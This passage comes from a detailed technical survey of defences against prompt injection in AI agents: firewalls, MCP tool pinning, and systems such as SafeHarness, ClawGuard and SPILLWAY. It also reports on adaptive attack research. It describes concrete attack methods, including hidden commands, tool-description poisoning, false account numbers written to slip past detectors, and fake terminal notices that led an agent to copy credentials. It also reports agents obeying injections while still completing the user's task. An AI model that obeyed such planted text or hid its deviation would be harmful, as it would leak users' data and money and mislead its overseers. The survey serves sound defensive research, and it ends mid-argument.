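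A developer could instead give the agent the embargoed results and tell it not to discuss them before Thursday. This has some appeal because the agent could use the results to avoid saying anything that would soon be wrong.

If the firewall withholds the draft, the developer can guarantee that its contents won't affect what the agent tells the shareholder. Someone could change the profit in the draft from £4 million to £9 million without affecting the answer, because nothing in the model's context depends on the figure. If the draft is in the context, the figure can influence every token the model produces, and only the model's training and instructions can prevent that.

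The model can reveal the figure without stating it. If someone asks whether the dividend is safe, it might answer more cautiously than it would have in a good quarter. It might also search the web for how markets react to profit warnings, which would reveal the news to the search company. A determined shareholder can ask the question in many ways, and an attacker can plant a command in another document telling the model to output the draft. El Lahib and colleagues showed how strongly a few pages in the context can change a model's answers, although they did not test what happens when the model is told to ignore such pages.

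Some agents need the draft, for instance to help its editor check the arithmetic. The rule allows this because the editor has the right to read the draft. But the agent should then answer shareholders in a separate conversation, with a new context that doesn't contain the draft.

### Tool descriptions reach the model before any call

An agent chooses a tool by reading descriptions that the tools' developers wrote. *MCP-ITP* (2026) notes that in MCP these descriptions enter the model's context when the client registers a server, before the agent calls any tool. An operator should therefore treat each description as a record that needs approval, with its own state, version and list of agents that may use the tool.

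In tool poisoning, an attacker puts instructions in a tool's description. For example, a weather tool's description might tell the agent to attach the user's contact list to every email it sends. Attackers can also write the instructions in invisible characters or hide them in the notes that explain the tool's parameters, as *MCPThreatHive* (2026) describes. Other attackers write descriptions that make the model prefer their tool to a trusted one.

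*MCP-ITP* reports that commands written for tool results are much less effective when attackers move them into tool descriptions. Attackers therefore need different wording for descriptions, which a detector trained on hostile web pages may not recognise.

A tool's description can misstate who made it. *ETDI* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who copies a document scanner's description, including the name of the company behind it. The client then lists two apparently identical tools, and the user or the model may pick the wrong one. *ETDI* proposes that clients verify where a tool definition came from before accepting it.

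A tool can also change after somebody has approved it, which security researchers call a "rug pull". *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, lists several forms: the developer replaces the description, moves the service to a different address, alters the code behind an unchanged description, or makes many small changes that add up. An attacker who has taken over the developer's account, or software that the tool depends on, could also be responsible. *MCPGuard* (2025) points out that MCP does not require versions to be signed or changes to be audited.

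### How often tools change

Four studies give an idea of how often approved tools change. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) and *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) tracked entries in the official MCP registry. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) looked at the tools themselves, and *ProbeID* (2026) repeated the same calls to 16 servers over 77 days.

| Source | What it compared | What changed |
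|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Successive versions of 8,900 servers | 51.1% changed their description, packages or address |
| Bharti | Registry entries, 30 days apart | 11.9% changed in some way, and 3.3% changed their description |
| *MCPEvol-Bench* | Each server's first tools and its latest version | Developers had modified 32.5% of the tools and deprecated 22.1% |
| *ProbeID* | Answers to identical calls | Seven tools behaved differently, although no server had changed its version number |

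Kraishan's figure is much higher than Bharti's partly because it covers up to a year and leaves out servers with only one version. Bharti found that the entries for three-quarters of servers did not change in almost 89 days.

Most of these changes are presumably ordinary maintenance. The most worrying group in Kraishan's data is 370 servers that kept their name but moved to a different host, which could result from a hijacking or from a developer changing hosting companies. None of these figures measures actual attacks. The registry also doesn't store the tool descriptions that the model reads, so Kraishan and Bharti could measure only the entries that advertise each server.

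### Pinning a tool to its reviewed version

Pinning restricts the agent to the version of a tool that somebody reviewed. It works by comparing hashes. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns text of any length into a short code, and changing a single character produces a different code.

1. During the review, the client fetches each tool's full definition, including its name, description and schemas, and puts it into a standard form.
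2. The reviewer reads that text. If they approve it, the client stores the text, its hash and the server's address.
3. Whenever the client connects, or the server announces a new list of tools, the client fetches the definitions again and computes their hashes in the same way.
4. If a hash matches, the model receives the approved description. If it doesn't match, or if the tool is new, the client withholds the tool until somebody has reviewed it.

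The standard form prevents false alarms over differences that don't matter. Bharti once compared two sets of hashes and wrongly concluded that 34 of 781 descriptions had changed, because only one of the two programs had removed extra spaces before hashing.

Checking every tool takes almost no resources, so there is little reason to check only those that seem likely to change. Bharti tested selective checking by ranking servers by how often they had changed before. Re-checking the top 5% caught only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next, and it missed all new servers.

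Reviewing changes takes more work than computing the hashes. Bharti counted about two changed descriptions a day for every 1,000 registry entries. At that rate, an organisation that uses 20 servers would have to review one roughly every 25 days. The real workload is probably higher, because the registry limits descriptions to 100 characters, while full tool definitions are much longer and *MCPEvol-Bench* found that developers revise them often.

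OpenAI uses a form of pinning in ChatGPT. According to a reply in the OpenAI forum thread *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, ChatGPT stores a reviewed snapshot of a published tool's description, and any change needs a new version and another review. The developer who started the thread had made a small change to a tool's description, and it didn't appear even after they deleted and reinstalled the plugin. For tools that a company adds to its own workspace, OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* makes the company's administrators responsible for checking that the server is safe.

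*MCP-38* criticises MCP clients for not alerting users when a tool's definition changes. ChatGPT's snapshot keeps the change from the model, but a reply in *MCP App updates / notification* confirms that administrators aren't notified when an app needs another review. The snapshot can therefore delay a correction as long as it would delay an attack, and users may get errors in the meantime if the server no longer accepts calls in the old form.

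The snapshot covers only the description. Calls still go to the developer's live server, as a reply in *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission* explains, so a developer can change what the tool does without changing the approved text. *ProbeID* found seven tools that changed in this way and kept the same version number throughout.

*ProbeID* proposes to detect such changes by repeating recorded calls and comparing the answers. Its check refused only three of the seven changed tools, and for three of the four it accepted, it had just one recorded call to compare. Many legitimate tools, such as weather services, also give a different answer every day, so a new answer is weak evidence of tampering. For now, approval determines what the model may read about a tool, and the firewall still has to inspect whatever the tool returns.

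## Putting the checks together, and the routes that go round them

No single check catches everything, so an operator who uses several has to decide their order and find out how text could reach the model without going through any of them.

### A working order

1. Release status comes first, because the check needs only the record's ID and the reader's rights. If the record fails, no later component has to open it. This matters when the detector or the rewriting model runs on another company's servers, since sending an embargoed draft there could itself be a disclosure.
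2. Format cleaning comes second, so that the detector reads decoded text. The cleaner should record what it removed, because a hidden command is a reason to distrust the rest of the document.
3. Detection comes before rewriting. A rewriting model can erase the signs that a detector looks for, or follow the attacker's command. A small classifier can only return a score, so it is safer for it to read the text first.
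4. Extraction or rewriting then produces the text that the agent will read. The firewall should run the format rules and the detector again on the result, because a rewriting model can introduce a command, as Bhagwatkar and colleagues' Sanitizer did.
5. A check on the agent's proposed action comes last. It still works after hostile text has reached the model, whichever way the text got there.

An agent can still use data from a document that a detector has flagged. If the agent needs only four typed values from a bill, for example, the firewall can extract them and mark them as coming from a suspect source. The action check can then apply stricter rules to any payment that uses them.

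### One email through all the checks

Suppose an accounts clerk asks a company's agent to pay the bill that Harlow Plumbing emailed that morning. An attacker has taken over the plumber's mailbox. A white-on-white sentence in the email tells the agent to forward the last ten bills to an outside address, and the attached PDF gives the attacker's account number in place of the plumber's.

1. The release-status check confirms that the clerk may read the shared mailbox and the email's sensitivity label. An email has no publication state, so the label and the clerk's rights decide the matter. The attachment may have its own label, so the firewall checks it separately.
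2. The format cleaner renders the message, removes the hidden sentence and marks the email as suspect. It also compares the PDF's extracted text with the page as displayed. They match, because the false account number is in plain view.
3. The detector gives the message and the PDF low scores, since what remains reads like an ordinary bill.
4. The extractor fills in the payee, account number, amount and due date. The account number has eight digits and the amount is within the limit, so the code passes all four values, still marked as suspect.
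5. The agent proposes a payment of £148.50 to the new account. The action check finds that the number differs from the one saved for Harlow Plumbing and holds the payment. The clerk sees both numbers and a note about the hidden sentence, and phones the plumber on a number from the company's own records.

Comparing the account numbers at the last step, rather than in the firewall during extraction, covers every payment, including one that uses a number from an earlier conversation. The last step also helps if the cleaner misses the hidden sentence and the agent tries to forward the ten bills. The action check can refuse because the clerk never mentioned the outside address.

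### Text that arrives by other routes

The first four checks protect only against text that goes through them. Developers may attach a filter to the tools that read web pages and emails but overlook other text the runtime adds to the context. In the example, the attacker could have put a command in the PDF's file name.

| Route | How an outsider's words get there | What the firewall can do |
|---|---|---|
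| Error messages | A remote server writes the error | Pass an error code and a fixed explanation |
| File names | The sender of an attachment chooses its name | Scan the name or replace it with an identifier |
| Terminal output | A program prints text from a log, package or server | Check it like any other tool result |
| Saved memory | The agent took notes on a hostile page last week | Store the source of each note and check the note again when the agent reads it |
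| Messages from other agents | Another agent quotes or summarises a page | Trust the message no more than the page |
| Links opened later | The linked page was not part of the document that the firewall checked | Check each page when the agent opens it |

Some of these remedies have drawbacks. A coding agent, for example, often needs the full text of an error to fix a bug. A fixed explanation would be useless to it, so the firewall has to scan the original error instead.

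*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents that work through a terminal. It divided what such an agent reads into 12 types, including configuration files, logs, error messages and files the agent itself produced. The researchers planted injections in file names, file contents, configuration files, archives and terminal output. Across 19 models and 26,220 attacked runs with no defence, the average attack success rate was 19.6%.

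A language model judged whether each attack had succeeded, and it may have missed some successes. In a sample that people also checked, it missed 24 of the 60 runs in which they found that the agent had followed the injection. (The sample deliberately included many disputed cases.)

Terminal output can mislead an agent. In one run, a user asked an agent running on GPT-4o-mini to remove insecure encryption from a Python project. The output of the agent's first command contained a fake notice that a security audit had blocked the work until someone verified the project's cloud credentials. The agent treated this as a necessary first step, so it read the credentials, copied them into a project file and then returned to the user's task.

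GPT-5 often made the same mistake. It followed 26.3% of injections but still completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a user who looked only at the finished work would often have seen nothing wrong. A false error message can also do damage without making the agent take a harmful action. For example, an agent that wrongly believes a file is missing may give up, which could be the attacker's only goal.

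Nguyen and colleagues recorded the route of each injection but report success rates by model, task and type of harm, so their results don't show whether, for example, file names are more dangerous than error messages. The rates varied by task, from 4.6% for an image-processing task to 51.6% for a technical-writing task.

The benefit of screening every route is limited by how well the filter detects attacks. On a set of tasks where attacks worked especially well, Nguyen and colleagues screened what the agent read with two general safety classifiers, Llama Guard and Qwen Guard. The attack success rate fell from 58.2% to about 44%. Telling the agent to follow only the user's original request, with a reminder after every result, reduced it to 14.3%. The comparison is rough because most models did not run the same tasks under every defence. The two classifiers were built mainly for chat safety,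 so a detector trained on injections might do better.

The software around the model also affects whether an attack works. When Nguyen and colleagues took 456 attacks that had worked in their simple terminal agent and repeated them in Claude Code or Codex, only 102 worked again.

The most reliable way to cover all the routes is to put the firewall at the single point where the runtime adds text to the context, and reject any text without a record of its source. Anthropic's probe in Claude Code, which scans shell output as well as files and web pages, is close to this.

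### Checking the exact copy that the agent reads

A website can send an ordinary page to people and a hostile one to AI agents. Each request reveals the visitor's network address and usually the software that sent it, and the server can use these details to choose which page to send. Scripts can then change the page after it loads.

If a firewall downloads a page, finds nothing wrong and reports the address as safe, the server can still send different content when the agent downloads the page itself. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. It can happen without any deception, for instance when somebody edits a shared document between the check and the agent's visit.

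To prevent this, the firewall should download the page once, save that copy, check it and give the model the resulting text. It should identify itself to the server in the same way as the agent would, because a request that looks like a security scanner's may get a clean page. If the firewall holds the page for review, the reviewer should look at the saved copy, because opening the link in an ordinary browser might show a harmless version.

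This is harder for an agent that clicks through live pages, because it can't work on a saved copy. The firewall has to check each new snapshot and confirm, just before a click, that the button still does what it did when the model chose it. It also has to check any page that opens through a link or redirect, even if the page that led there was safe.

### SafeHarness: marking suspect text for later checks

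Three designs published in 2026 combine checks on incoming text with checks on actions, but divide the work between them differently. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) passes information from one check to the next. It first removes hidden characters and HTML comments, then searches for stock injection phrases. If it finds one, a judging model rewrites the text to keep the facts and drop the commands. Searching first saves model calls, but a reworded attack that matches no phrase never reaches the judging model. An operator can avoid this by sending all text to the model, which takes more calls.

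The system marks flagged text as untrusted and then sends the next tool call to a judging model, even if simple rules would have approved it. If more than 30% of the last 20 actions have raised an alarm, every later call also goes to the judge. Before consulting the judge, the system checks whether the agent has permission to use the tool, so it doesn't run the judge on a call it would refuse anyway.

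If the judge flags a call as caused by an injection, the system restores the last saved state and withdraws the most dangerous tools. It makes those tools available again gradually, after runs of five safe actions.

Starting messages from other agents at medium trust seems too generous when tool results start at low trust. An agent that has summarised a hostile web page could raise the trust level of the page's claims just by repeating them.

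Lin and colleagues tested the system on 200 tasks with simulated tools. The table shows attack success rates for the simplest of their three agents, which ran on DeepSeek-V3.2 without extended reasoning.

| Attack | No defence | SafeHarness |
|---|---|---|
| Commands in tool results | 43.5% | 25.5% |
| Altered tool descriptions | 50.0% | 27.5% |
| False conversation history | 55.5% | 36.0% |

These figures match the share of attacked tasks in which the agent did anything unsafe, whether or not it was obeying an injection. Many of the tasks were dangerous to begin with, and the agent should refuse 63% of those in the full benchmark. With no attack and no defence, the agent acted unsafely in 47.7% of the tasks it responded to. With commands planted in tool results, the figure was 44.6%. The test therefore shows that SafeHarness made the agent behave more safely, but not how many injections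 the system stopped.

False history was especially hard to stop in an agent that kept a memory of useful skills, where SafeHarness reduced the attack success rate only from 70.0% to 54.0%.

### ClawGuard: rules the user confirms before work starts

*CLAWGUARD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) relies mostly on controlling actions. It removes secrets such as passwords and access keys from tool results and from the agent's outgoing calls, but it leaves injected commands in the results.

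Before the agent reads any outside content, a model drafts rules from the user's request, and the user can correct them. The rules list the commands, files and web addresses that the agent may use. The operator adds fixed prohibitions that override the drafted rules. Code then checks each tool call against the rules, and the user decides on any call the rules don't cover.

In one example, a user asks an agent to summarise three blog posts and save the summary in a reports folder. The third post contains a command to send the user's private login key to an outside server, and the agent tries to obey it. The code blocks the call because the task's rules don't allow shell commands and, separately, because the operator's rules protect the folder that holds the key. The agent then saves the summary as the user asked.

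Zhao and colleagues tested five recent models. On three benchmarks that put attacks in web pages and local files, at most 6.2% of attacks succeeded without a defence, and at most 0.9% with ClawGuard. They describe the ClawGuard result as perfect protection, although their table records a few successful attacks on InjecAgent. ClawGuard made a larger difference against hostile skill files, which are instructions that extend what an agent can do, and against attacks through MCP tools. Averaged over the five models, it cut the attack success rate from 34.3% to 8.3% for skill files, and from 37.9% to 10.5% and from 23.4% to 5.4% on two benchmarks of MCP attacks.

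During these tests, the system automatically refused every call that it would normally have referred to the user. In practice, a tired user might approve a harmful call. A model also read and checked each skill file before the agent could use it, so the rules on tool calls may not fully explain that result.

### SPILLWAY: separating targets from text

In *SPILLWAY*, Lim, Chang and Lee (2026) separate the question of which text the agent may read from the question of where its actions may go. They answer the second mainly with ordinary code. Many tools return data in named fields, and an attacker can usually write only in some of them, such as the body of an email but not the sender field.

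When the agent proposes to send an email or make a payment, the code checks the recipient. It allows the call if the user named the recipient, or if a tool returned the recipient in a suitable field and the address doesn't also appear in free text. So the agent can reply to an email's sender, but can't normally write to an address in the email's body.

This rule would also refuse some legitimate requests, such as sending a report to an address in the meeting notes. Fixed rules permit some of these. Many others are allowed only if a local model judges that the user's request implies both the recipient and the content. The model can't approve a target that was in text the sanitiser removed. In a test without the sanitiser, the same model approved a payment to an attacker's account because the user had asked the agent to pay a bill.

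The sanitiser uses fixed rules to remove imitation chat markers, passages that give the agent orders, and claims that a payee's account number has changed. The table shows how the whole system did against four sets of fixed attack texts.

| Attack texts | No defence | SPILLWAY |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's standard attack, average of three models | 30.5% | 0% |
| Imitation chat markers, Qwen3 8B | 24.5% (office), 64.8% (Slack) | 0% |
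| AutoDojo texts written to defeat another defence, GPT-4o-mini | 32.9–57.1% | 0% |
| Texts from a model trained to attack agents, GPT-4o-mini | 56.8% | 0.6% |

On AgentDojo, benign utility fell from 54.0% to 52.2%, and utility under attack rose from 41.7% to 47.4%. The system added less than half a second per task in a timing test.

One of the removal rules deletes any passage between the exact tags that AgentDojo's standard attack uses. A real attacker has no reason to use those tags, so the rule gives the sanitiser an unfair advantage on this benchmark. Adding the sanitiser raised utility under attack by about 10 percentage points in the Slack and travel settings, and the rule may explain some of that gain. It doesn't explain the 0% attack success rate, because the checks on actions also achieved 0% without the sanitiser when Lim and colleagues tested them on Qwen3 8B.

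Lim and colleagues also used four of the 389 AutoDojo cases to develop other rules. On two new sets of 144 banking cases, the attack success rates were 1.4% and 0%.

The target check doesn't stop an agent from sending the wrong content to the right person. It also depends on the attacker being unable to fill in the trusted fields. In one test, malicious emails came from the attacker's own address. The check still blocked the only attack that had worked on an undefended agent, because the email body also contained that address. Under the published rules, a request to reply with private information might have passed if it hadn't included the address.

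### Where checks on actions are hardest

A tool for sending email has a separate field for the recipient, so code can easily find and check the address, but a shell command can combine several programs, files and destinations in one line of text. Nguyen and colleagues built simplified versions of two existing methods of restricting actions, Progent and CaMeL, for their terminal agents. Neither measurably reduced the attack success rate for any of five models. With Progent, the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 6.5% to 27.1%. Because the versions were simplified, these results may not apply to the original systems.

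The rules in ClawGuard's blog example avoid this difficulty by forbidding all shell commands. That works for a summary, but many programming tasks require a shell, and the operator then has to rely more on isolating the machine that runs the commands and limiting its network access.

### When a check fails or times out

A check that fails open passes the content when it can't reach a decision, and one that fails closed withholds it. ClawGuard blocks the call if the user doesn't respond to an approval request in time. SPILLWAY also fails closed, because its code treats a missing answer from the judging model as a no. The agent then receives a message asking it to use values from the user's request, so a refusal doesn't have to end the task.

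A release-status check should always fail closed, because the harm begins when the model reads the record. Failing closed is also sensible when a format cleaner crashes on a damaged file, because an attacker may have damaged it on purpose.

The choice is less obvious for a detector. If it fails open, an attacker can try to get a command past it with a document so long or complicated that the check times out. If it fails closed, an outage at the detector's host can stop every agent, and frustrated staff may turn the firewall off. An operator can instead let the agent read the unchecked text but remove its ability to pay, send or delete anything. SafeHarness reduces permissions in a similar way after it detects an attack. But hostile text may still be in the context after five safe actions, so keeping the restriction until the conversation ends would be safer than automatically restoring the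 tools at that point.

When the firewall blocks a document, it sends the agent a notice. If that notice quotes the suspicious passage to explain the decision, the firewall itself delivers the attacker's text to the model.

### Why miss rates don't simply multiply

Suppose a detector misses 10% of attacks, and so does a rewriting model. We can multiply the two rates, and expect 1% of attacks to get past both, only if their errors are independent. This means that an attack that gets past the detector is no more likely than any other to get past the rewriting model.

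The share of attacks that gets past both is P(A) × P(B | A), where P(A) is the detector's miss rate and P(B | A) is the rewriting model's miss rate on the attacks that the detector missed. Suppose the detector misses 100 of 1,000 attacks. If the rewriting model misses 10 of those 100, 1% of all attacks get through. But the 100 may be the most subtly worded, and the rewriting model might miss 60 of them. Then 6% get through, even though the rewriting model's overall miss rate could still be 10%. If each has an overall miss rate of 10%, the share that gets past both could be anywhere from 0% to 10%.

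Two checks that look at the same evidence are likely to make overlapping errors. Checks that judge only wording would probably all miss a false account number, while comparing it with the saved number could catch it. Average scores don't show how much the errors overlap. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the attack success rate was 43.8% with Qwen Guard and 44.0% with Llama Guard, but the two may have missed different attacks.

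Adding a check can make a system less safe if the new check can overrule an old one, as when SPILLWAY's judging model approved the payment to the attacker's account. Each extra filter can also block harmless results that the others would pass. An operator should therefore run the same attacks and the same harmless documents through the whole sequence and count how many of each get through.

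## What happens when the attacker adapts

Running the same attacks through the whole firewall shows an operator how well it stops those attacks, but a real attacker whose text fails can change it and try again. A static attack is a fixed text that researchers replay against every defence, while an adaptive attack is one they revise in response to the defended agent's behaviour.

### Why a low static score means little

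A filter can get a low attack success rate just by recognising the text of one attack. SPILLWAY's rule against the tags in AgentDojo's standard attack, for example, does nothing against an attacker who leaves them out.

Sometimes a low attack success rate is due to the agent's model rather than the filter. When Ma and colleagues ran AgentDojo's standard attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, it succeeded in only 0.3% of cases, so almost any filter in front of that model would have looked effective.

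*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed that attackers who adapt to a defence can bypass it. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attacks in the 2025 paper bypassed twelve popular defences and raised attack success rates from nearly 0% to over 90%.

An attack is adaptive only against the defence the attacker tried it on. Lim and colleagues reported that SPILLWAY stopped every text in a set from AutoDojo, but AutoDojo had generated those texts against a different defence, so they were static attacks for SPILLWAY.

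Adaptive tests can also be too weak. Ma and colleagues note that in 2020 image-recognition researchers broke thirteen defences whose designers had already tested them with adaptive attacks. The adaptive test that PromptArmor's designers ran may also have been too weak, since PromptArmor did far better in it than against the three-stage attack by Bhagwatkar and colleagues.

### AutoDojo: an attacker who sees only success or failure

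AutoDojo's attacker fits the usual threat model and can repeatedly submit new versions of a text. They don't know which defence the agent has or exactly what the user will ask, and they learn only whether an attack worked. This feedback is realistic for someone who redirects payments to their own account, because they can count the payments that arrive.

The search for a better text works like this:

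1. AutoDojo tries texts from earlier attacks and ranks them by how often they succeed.
2. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro in the main tests, reads the five best and suggests why some worked and what kind of defence is probably present.
3. The model writes one new text, usually by revising a successful one or combining two.
4. AutoDojo puts the text into the bill or review and runs the agent on several user tasks that involve reading it. If the agent carries out the attacker's goal in three of eight tasks, the text scores 3.
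5. After six rounds, AutoDojo keeps the best new text.

Ma and colleagues tested ten defences with five models on 389 attacked cases from three of AgentDojo's four settings (banking, Slack and travel). They left out the office workspace because agents there often completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's, which would have given the search little useful feedback.

Two of the defences leave the content intact. One adds a reminder to every tool result not to follow instructions in it, and the other, spotlighting, marks where the result begins and ends. Four others are filters. Ma and colleagues used three detectors, Prompt Guard, PIGuard and ProtectAI's model, as sanitisers by scoring each sentence and removing the ones flagged. The fourth filter, DataFilter, rewrote the result as it normally does.

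The last four defences restrict actions:

- Progent has a model turn the user's request into rules for tool calls, which ordinary code enforces.
- DRIFT plans the tool calls in advance and has a model check any departure from the plan.
- ROPE blocks a call if a sensitive argument came from untrusted content.
- CaMeL runs a program written from the user's request alone.

These are the results for GPT-4o-mini:

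| Defence | Benign utility | Attack success, static | Attack success, AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Spotlighting | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| Prompt Guard | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
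| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

AutoDojo sometimes did worse than the static attack because Ma and colleagues counted only newly written texts. Blunt commands work well against weak defences, and a real attacker could use whichever text worked better.

One banking case shows how PIGuard went from 0% to 28%. The user asked the agent to pay a bill. The static attack put an explicit command in the bill, and PIGuard removed almost all of it. AutoDojo's search replaced the command with a false fact, making the attacker's account part of the payment details. PIGuard is built to detect commands, and no sentence looked like an explicit instruction, so it passed the bill unchanged. The agent then paid the attacker and told the user that the bill was settled.

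PIGuard still roughly halved AutoDojo's success rate, from 52.4% to 28.0%, but the agent completed about a third fewer tasks when there was no attack. The tradeoff is worse on models that resist injections better. With Claude Haiku 4.5, PIGuard reduced AutoDojo's success rate from 1.8% to 0.8%, and the share of tasks completed without an attack fell from 70.2% to 47.4%.

A stronger model didn't make the filter secure either. With DeepSeek-v4-Pro, PIGuard stopped every static attack, but AutoDojo succeeded in 8.2% of cases, a higher rate than the static attack achieved on the same model with no defence.

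The pattern was similar on a second benchmark, AgentDyn, which covers GitHub, shopping and daily-life tasks. With GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo raised the attack success rate from 6.6% to 14.8% against PIGuard, from 8.2% to 19.1% against ProtectAI and from 21.4% to 36.6% against DataFilter. Ma and colleagues ran each test only once, so small differences between defences may be due to chance.

### How much the user leaves to the content

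Ma and colleagues also broke down the results by how much the user leaves to outside content. In fully specified tasks, the user leaves nothing open. In param-open tasks, outside content supplies details such as an account number. In action-open tasks, it determines the action itself, as when the user asks the agent to do everything on an online to-do list.

Here are AutoDojo's success rates on GPT-4o-mini for each type of task, with the benign utility across all tasks for comparison.

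| Defence | Action-open | Param-open | Fully specified | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 60.5% | 32.3% | 66.7% |
| PIGuard | 54.2% | 31.1% | 17.3% | 43.9% |
| ProtectAI | 45.8% | 18.5% | 3.9% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter | 54.2% | 38.2% | 20.5% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 8.3% | 10.1% | 3.1% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | 4.2% | 8.0% | 3.9% | 49.1% |
| ROPE | 8.3% | 4.6% | 3.1% | 59.6% |

ProtectAI's average of 15.4% combines two very different results. AutoDojo rarely beat it when the user had specified everything, but succeeded nearly half the time when the user had left the action open. If the user asks the agent to do whatever is on a list, an attacker can add an item to the list. The item doesn't have to override the user's request, because the user has in effect asked for it.

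The action-open figures come from only four user tasks and 24 attacked cases, so 54.2% is 13 cases. On AgentDyn, the same ordering appeared in the GitHub and shopping settings but not in the daily-life setting, where an undefended GPT-4o-mini was highly vulnerable to AutoDojo whatever the user had specified.

Attack success against Progent, DRIFT and ROPE stayed at or below 11% for every type of task on the three models in the main comparison. An exception came from DeepSeek-v4-Flash, one of the other two models, where AutoDojo succeeded against Progent in five of the 24 action-open cases.

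On many action-open tasks, Progent and DRIFT allow only tools that read data. This blocks an attacker's payment, but presumably also blocks a genuine payment on the user's to-do list unless the system later relaxes the rule. Benign utility falls only slightly on AgentDojo, partly because it has so few of these tasks. On AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini's benign utility fell from 46.7% to 6.7% with Progent, 18.3% with DRIFT and 43.3% with ROPE.

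The comparison warrants some caution. To save money, Ma and colleagues had AutoDojo develop its texts against versions of Progent and DRIFT that used a cheaper helper model, then measured success against the versions with GPT-4o. AutoDojo had an advantage against the filters because it developed its texts against them directly. ROPE and AutoDojo come from largely the same researchers. Nguyen and colleagues found that a simplified Progent gave terminal agents no measurable protection, so these results may not carry over to agents that run shell commands.

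### BrowseSafe-Adapt and the agent with a firewall

Chen and colleagues built a better-informed attacker, BrowseSafe-Adapt, which starts with injections from their BrowseSafe++ dataset. When an injection fails, one model reviews what the agent did and explains the failure, and another rewrites the injection. The test environment then returns to its starting state so the attacker can retry the same task. The search keeps a record of different strategies and sometimes starts afresh to avoid repeatedly refining one bad idea.

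They ran it on seven agents, with 1,024 tasks per agent and up to 64 attempts per task. The two middle columns separate goals that change only the agent's answer from goals that change something else, such as a file or a message.

| Agent | Original injection | Adapted, answer goals | Adapted, other goals | Adapted, all goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 40.57% | 7.90% | 30.66% |
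| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 81.43% | 28.52% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 86.00% | 59.45% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 96.86% | 83.51% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 98.00% | 82.13% | 93.55% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 96.86% | 90.03% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 97.00% | 91.41% | 95.41% |

The original injections barely distinguished the agents. Before the attacker adapted, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the same score, and GPT-5.5's was 0.1 percentage points lower. After the attacker adapted, the three agents' scores differed by up to 30 points. On 284 of the tasks, the attacker eventually succeeded against all seven agents.

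None of these agents had a firewall, so the table measures only the models' own resistance. In a separate test of filtering with the same tasks and the same search, Chen and colleagues had BrowseSafe-Guard screen every page for the Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agent.

| Attempts allowed | Without the detector | With the detector | Reduction in successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original injection) | 4.00% | 1.37% | 66% |
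| 8 | 78.91% | 60.35% | 24% |
| 64 | 93.55% | 84.18% | 10% |

The detector stopped two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded when the attacker had one attempt, but only a tenth when the attacker had 64. It did somewhat better against attacks meant to change files, messages or other data, where the attacker succeeded within 64 attempts on 66.67% of tasks instead of 82.13%.

The attacker must have been improving the text, because repetition alone would have produced a much lower success rate. If every attempt had an independent 1.37% chance of success, at least one of eight attempts would succeed about 10% of the time (1 − 0.9863⁸), but the actual figure was 60.35%.

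The detector had passed the page in 848 of the 862 successful attacks. In the other 14, the attack succeeded even though the detector blocked the page. Some of these attackers only wanted to disrupt the task, which blocking the page can do by itself.

A user might not notice most of the successful attacks on files, messages or other data, because the agent also completed the user's task in 182 of the 194 cases.

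### Newer models and stronger attackers

Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested newer models against a group of 16 cooperating agents that had up to 320 attempts per scenario. In each of the 100 scenarios, the attacker tried to trigger a tool call unrelated to the user's task. Most of these calls were harmless in themselves, so a model usually couldn't resist the attack just by recognising a dangerous action. The test therefore measures whether a model follows instructions from the wrong source.

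With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted all of the first 150 attempts in 34% of scenarios and every attempt in 10%. As the target, Gemini 4 Argon resisted the first 150 attempts in 87% of scenarios and every attempt in 66%. Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, resisted every attempt in 1% of scenarios.

The attacker's ability mattered too. Three older Gemini models failed to break Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts, while Argon succeeded against itself in 13 scenarios. A defence that holds against today's attackers may therefore fail when better models become cheap to rent.

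The researchers had turned off Google's defences outside the model for these tests. They left those defences on in one small test, in which an attacker running on GLM-5.3 tried 80 AgentDojo scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash. The attacker succeeded in six scenarios within 25 attempts, while an earlier public attack succeeded in two. The researchers didn't repeat this test with the defences off, so it is unclear how many attacks the defences stopped.

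### A theorem about filters that are faster than the model

These experiments don't show whether a much better filter is possible. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no efficient filter can work.

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a fixed amount of computing time to solve. In the best-known design, the solver has to square a number many times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a product of two large primes. Each step needs the previous result, so extra computers don't help. Somebody who knows the two primes can take a shortcut, so the puzzle is quick to make.

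The argument then runs as follows:

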